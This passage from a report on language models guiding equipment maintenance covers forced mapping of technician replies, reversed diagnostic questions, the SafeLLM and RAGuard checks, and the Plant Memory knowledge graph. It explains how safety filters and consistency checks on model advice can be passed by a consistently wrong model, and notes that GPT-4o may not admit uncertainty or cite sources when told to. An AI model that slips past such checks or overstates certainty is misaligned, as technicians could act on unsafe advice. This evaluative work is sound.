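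The original prompt gave conflicting instructions. It told the model to suggest exactly one action per turn and, three rules later, to suggest none if the reply matched nothing. The researchers also tried a prompt that presented suggesting a step and abstaining as equal options. With this prompt, forced mapping fell from 16% to 9% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 22% to 12% for Nemotron and from 26% to 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

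Gil de Avalle and colleagues consider this prompt impractical because they think it drops other instructions the model needs. But it still includes the instructions to give the next step and to stop at the end of the procedure. The researchers reran only the off-procedure replies, so the effect on ordinary steps is unknown. A maintenance department could easily measure that effect, and the prompt looks like a low-effort improvement.

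After a forced mapping or fabrication, the models chose the right step on the next turn only 1% to 9% of the time. The scripted technician carried on as if the model had said nothing odd. A real technician might object or follow the bad advice, so these rates may not hold in a workshop.

Many models were also poor at recognising the end of a procedure. GPT-4o Mini recognised it in only 39% of cases, while Qwen3 235B did in 98.5%. The scoring may exaggerate the problem, because a program counted a response as naming a step if they shared as little as 5% of their words. A model that wrote "the part is now correctly placed, so you are finished" could easily be marked wrong.

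All ten models are much less capable than the current best models, but some newer ones have a similar weakness. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turned 118 expert rules for building equipment into multiple-choice questions. Each question lists sensor readings and asks for the likely cause or repair. The researchers then reversed the comparisons, so that "above 4 psi" became "below 4 psi". They also added the option "None of the above", which was now the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer on 63% of the reversed questions and chose "None of the above" on only 21%. None of the eight models in this test chose "None of the above" more than 24% of the time.

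Reversing a comparison doesn't always rule out the old answer. In one of the original questions, a chiller is switched off but draws more than 5 kW, and the answer is that an oil heater may be running. If the chiller drew less than 5 kW, an oil heater would still be a sensible guess. The researchers checked the reversed questions by hand, but the 63% may include some answers that are still sensible after the reversal.

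### SafeLLM and checks on the advice

A program can easily check that a suggested step exists, but forced mapping passes that check. Gil de Avalle and colleagues recommend a separate check that the technician's reply supports the step. A program could do part of this second check by letting the model choose only from the current step's branches and "none of these". This restriction would prevent the jump to realigning the guide rail, but the model could still assume there was no burr and send the technician to the cutting tool.

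An early proposal for checking maintenance advice came from the University of Hull. Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024), in *SafeLLM*, wanted a model to read offshore wind turbine alarms and recommend repairs. One wind farm, Teesside, had produced up to 500 alarms in a day, many of them presumably a nuisance. The design had two checks:

- A safety filter compared each recommendation with a dictionary of unsafe statements and alerted a manager if they were too similar.
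- A hallucination check had the model answer the same question several times and flagged answers that differed too much from the others.

The researchers could not test the design on real repairs because the Teesside notes were too terse. Entries such as "Work in A4" do not show what the technician did. The researchers instead used safe and unsafe sentences that ChatGPT wrote in ten categories, such as risk assessment. Their proposed similarity measure sorted 50% to 85% of the sentences correctly, depending on the category, where guessing would give about 50%. Cosine similarity, the standard measure, did better in seven of the ten categories. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same sentences, so both sets of scores are optimistic.

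Similarity is a doubtful basis for a safety filter because "fall protection is required" and "fall protection is not required" differ by one word. The paper illustrates its hallucination check with a single example. The check would miss a model that always responds to the scoring mark with "Realign the guide rail", because the model's answers would all agree.

*RAGuard* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by members of the same team, changes what the model reads. Its system searches technical manuals and safety rules separately and always passes on some results from each. On 100 maintenance questions, the share of relevant safety passages it found rose from almost none to more than 50%. That score doesn't show whether the resulting advice was safe, but a separate safety search would suit the lockout-tagout question, where the technician needs another document more than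 a refusal.

### How Plant Memory builds and checks its records

Plant Memory follows the approach of technical language processing. It stores each statement from a work order as a separate fact, along with the original wording, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a status of proposed, verified or rejected. The facts form a knowledge graph, a network that links machines, parts, failures and causes.

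Raj's rules look first at the order's structured fields, then at the technician's remarks, the short description and the parts issued from the store. Take the order "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng", and suppose that it has no machine code or remarks and that the store issued a bearing for it. The rules would produce roughly these facts:

| Field | Value | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Dryer elevator | Its name and the plant area "Parb." | 0.85 |
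| Component | Bearing | "brg", confirmed by the issued part | 0.92 |
| Failure mode | Bearing wear | The default for a bearing | 0.55 |
| Root cause | None | No evidence | – |

The failure mode is weakly supported, because the order shows only that someone changed the bearing, possibly as routine maintenance. Plant Memory labels the value as inferred and gives it low confidence, which moves it towards the front of the review queue. A reviewer sees the source text and can verify, correct or reject the value.

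A language model can be used to check the values that the rules assign. If the model's answer differs, the rules' value stays, but the confidence in that value drops by 0.15 so that a person will probably look at it sooner. Raj first let the model overrule the rules, but it interpreted the label "Preventive" literally and reclassified real failures as planned work, which removed 99 failures from the records. He then chose the current arrangement, in which the model raised accuracy on the repair action from 93% to 95% and on the symptom from 60% to 61%.

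The system also writes a question when a machine has failed in the same way at least twice and fewer than half of those failures have a well-supported cause. It suggests that the technician who has worked on those failures most answer it. The answer enters the store as a proposed fact. Terms missing from the vocabulary go to an engineer, who can add or reject them.

Other AI systems can query the store. They are instructed to cite the work orders, describe proposed facts as unverified, and recommend asking a technician when there is little evidence.

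### What the 28 diagnostic questions measured

Raj tested the diagnoses with 28 questions of the form "this machine keeps failing in this way, so what is the most likely cause?" Plant Memory's first answer was right for 23 (82%), and the right cause was among its first three answers for 27. Taking the most common entry in the cause column gave 15 right answers (54%).

The orders were the same synthetic ones that Raj used to test extraction, so results at a real plant would probably be worse. Raj suggests starting with 50 to 100 hand-labelled orders from that plant.

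The test also left out the two parts that depend most on behaviour. No technicians reviewed any facts. A program marked everything from the structured fields as verified, so "verified" meant only that the software had read the field. The answers came directly from Plant Memory's ranking formula, so the test did not show whether an AI assistant would follow the instructions to cite orders and admit uncertainty. Bui and colleagues' experience with GPT-4o suggests that it might not.

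### Real citations behind wrong causes

All 28 answers, including the five wrong ones, cited work orders. For two of the wrong answers, technicians had usually written "life over" in the work orders' cause column, meaning the part had worn out normally, when the real cause was poor lubrication or moisture. An engineer who checked the citations would have found orders that agreed with the diagnosis.

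The ranking formula can reinforce such a habit. For each cause, it adds 1 for every order with a verified fact, the fact's confidence for every order with a proposed fact, and 2 for a technician's verified statement about the machine. It then divides by the total for all causes. Suppose three verified orders for an elevator give "life over" as a routine entry, and a technician explains the failures by stating that nobody ever greases the bearing. Normal wear scores 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6, which Plant Memory rates as high confidence, and poor lubrication scores 0.4.

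It would help to record separately whether a fact matches the work order and whether someone confirmed the cause, for example by inspecting the bearing. A reviewer at a screen can usually judge only the match. The same distinction would help with forced mapping, where the model cites a real step without a reason to use it now.

A checked store may also not contain the current fault. EnrichLog, the log system that retrieved explanations of past entries, had a similar limit with new kinds of message. When a machine has fewer than three explained failures, Plant Memory adds failures from machines of the same type at half weight. This is sensible for a familiar problem, but the added failures could suggest an unrelated cause for a new one. The answer includes a warning about sparse evidence, which gives the engineer some reason to doubt it.

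Raj's synthetic data included such a fault. From the tenth month, a conveyor's gearbox leaked oil because its breather, a small air vent, was blocked, and the vocabulary had no term for the leak or its cause. Plant Memory flagged all seven orders with failures outside its vocabulary, but each flag depended on a work order that somebody had already written. The first technician to see the leak would have had to find the blocked breather without help from the store, and the next would have benefited only if the first had recorded the cause.
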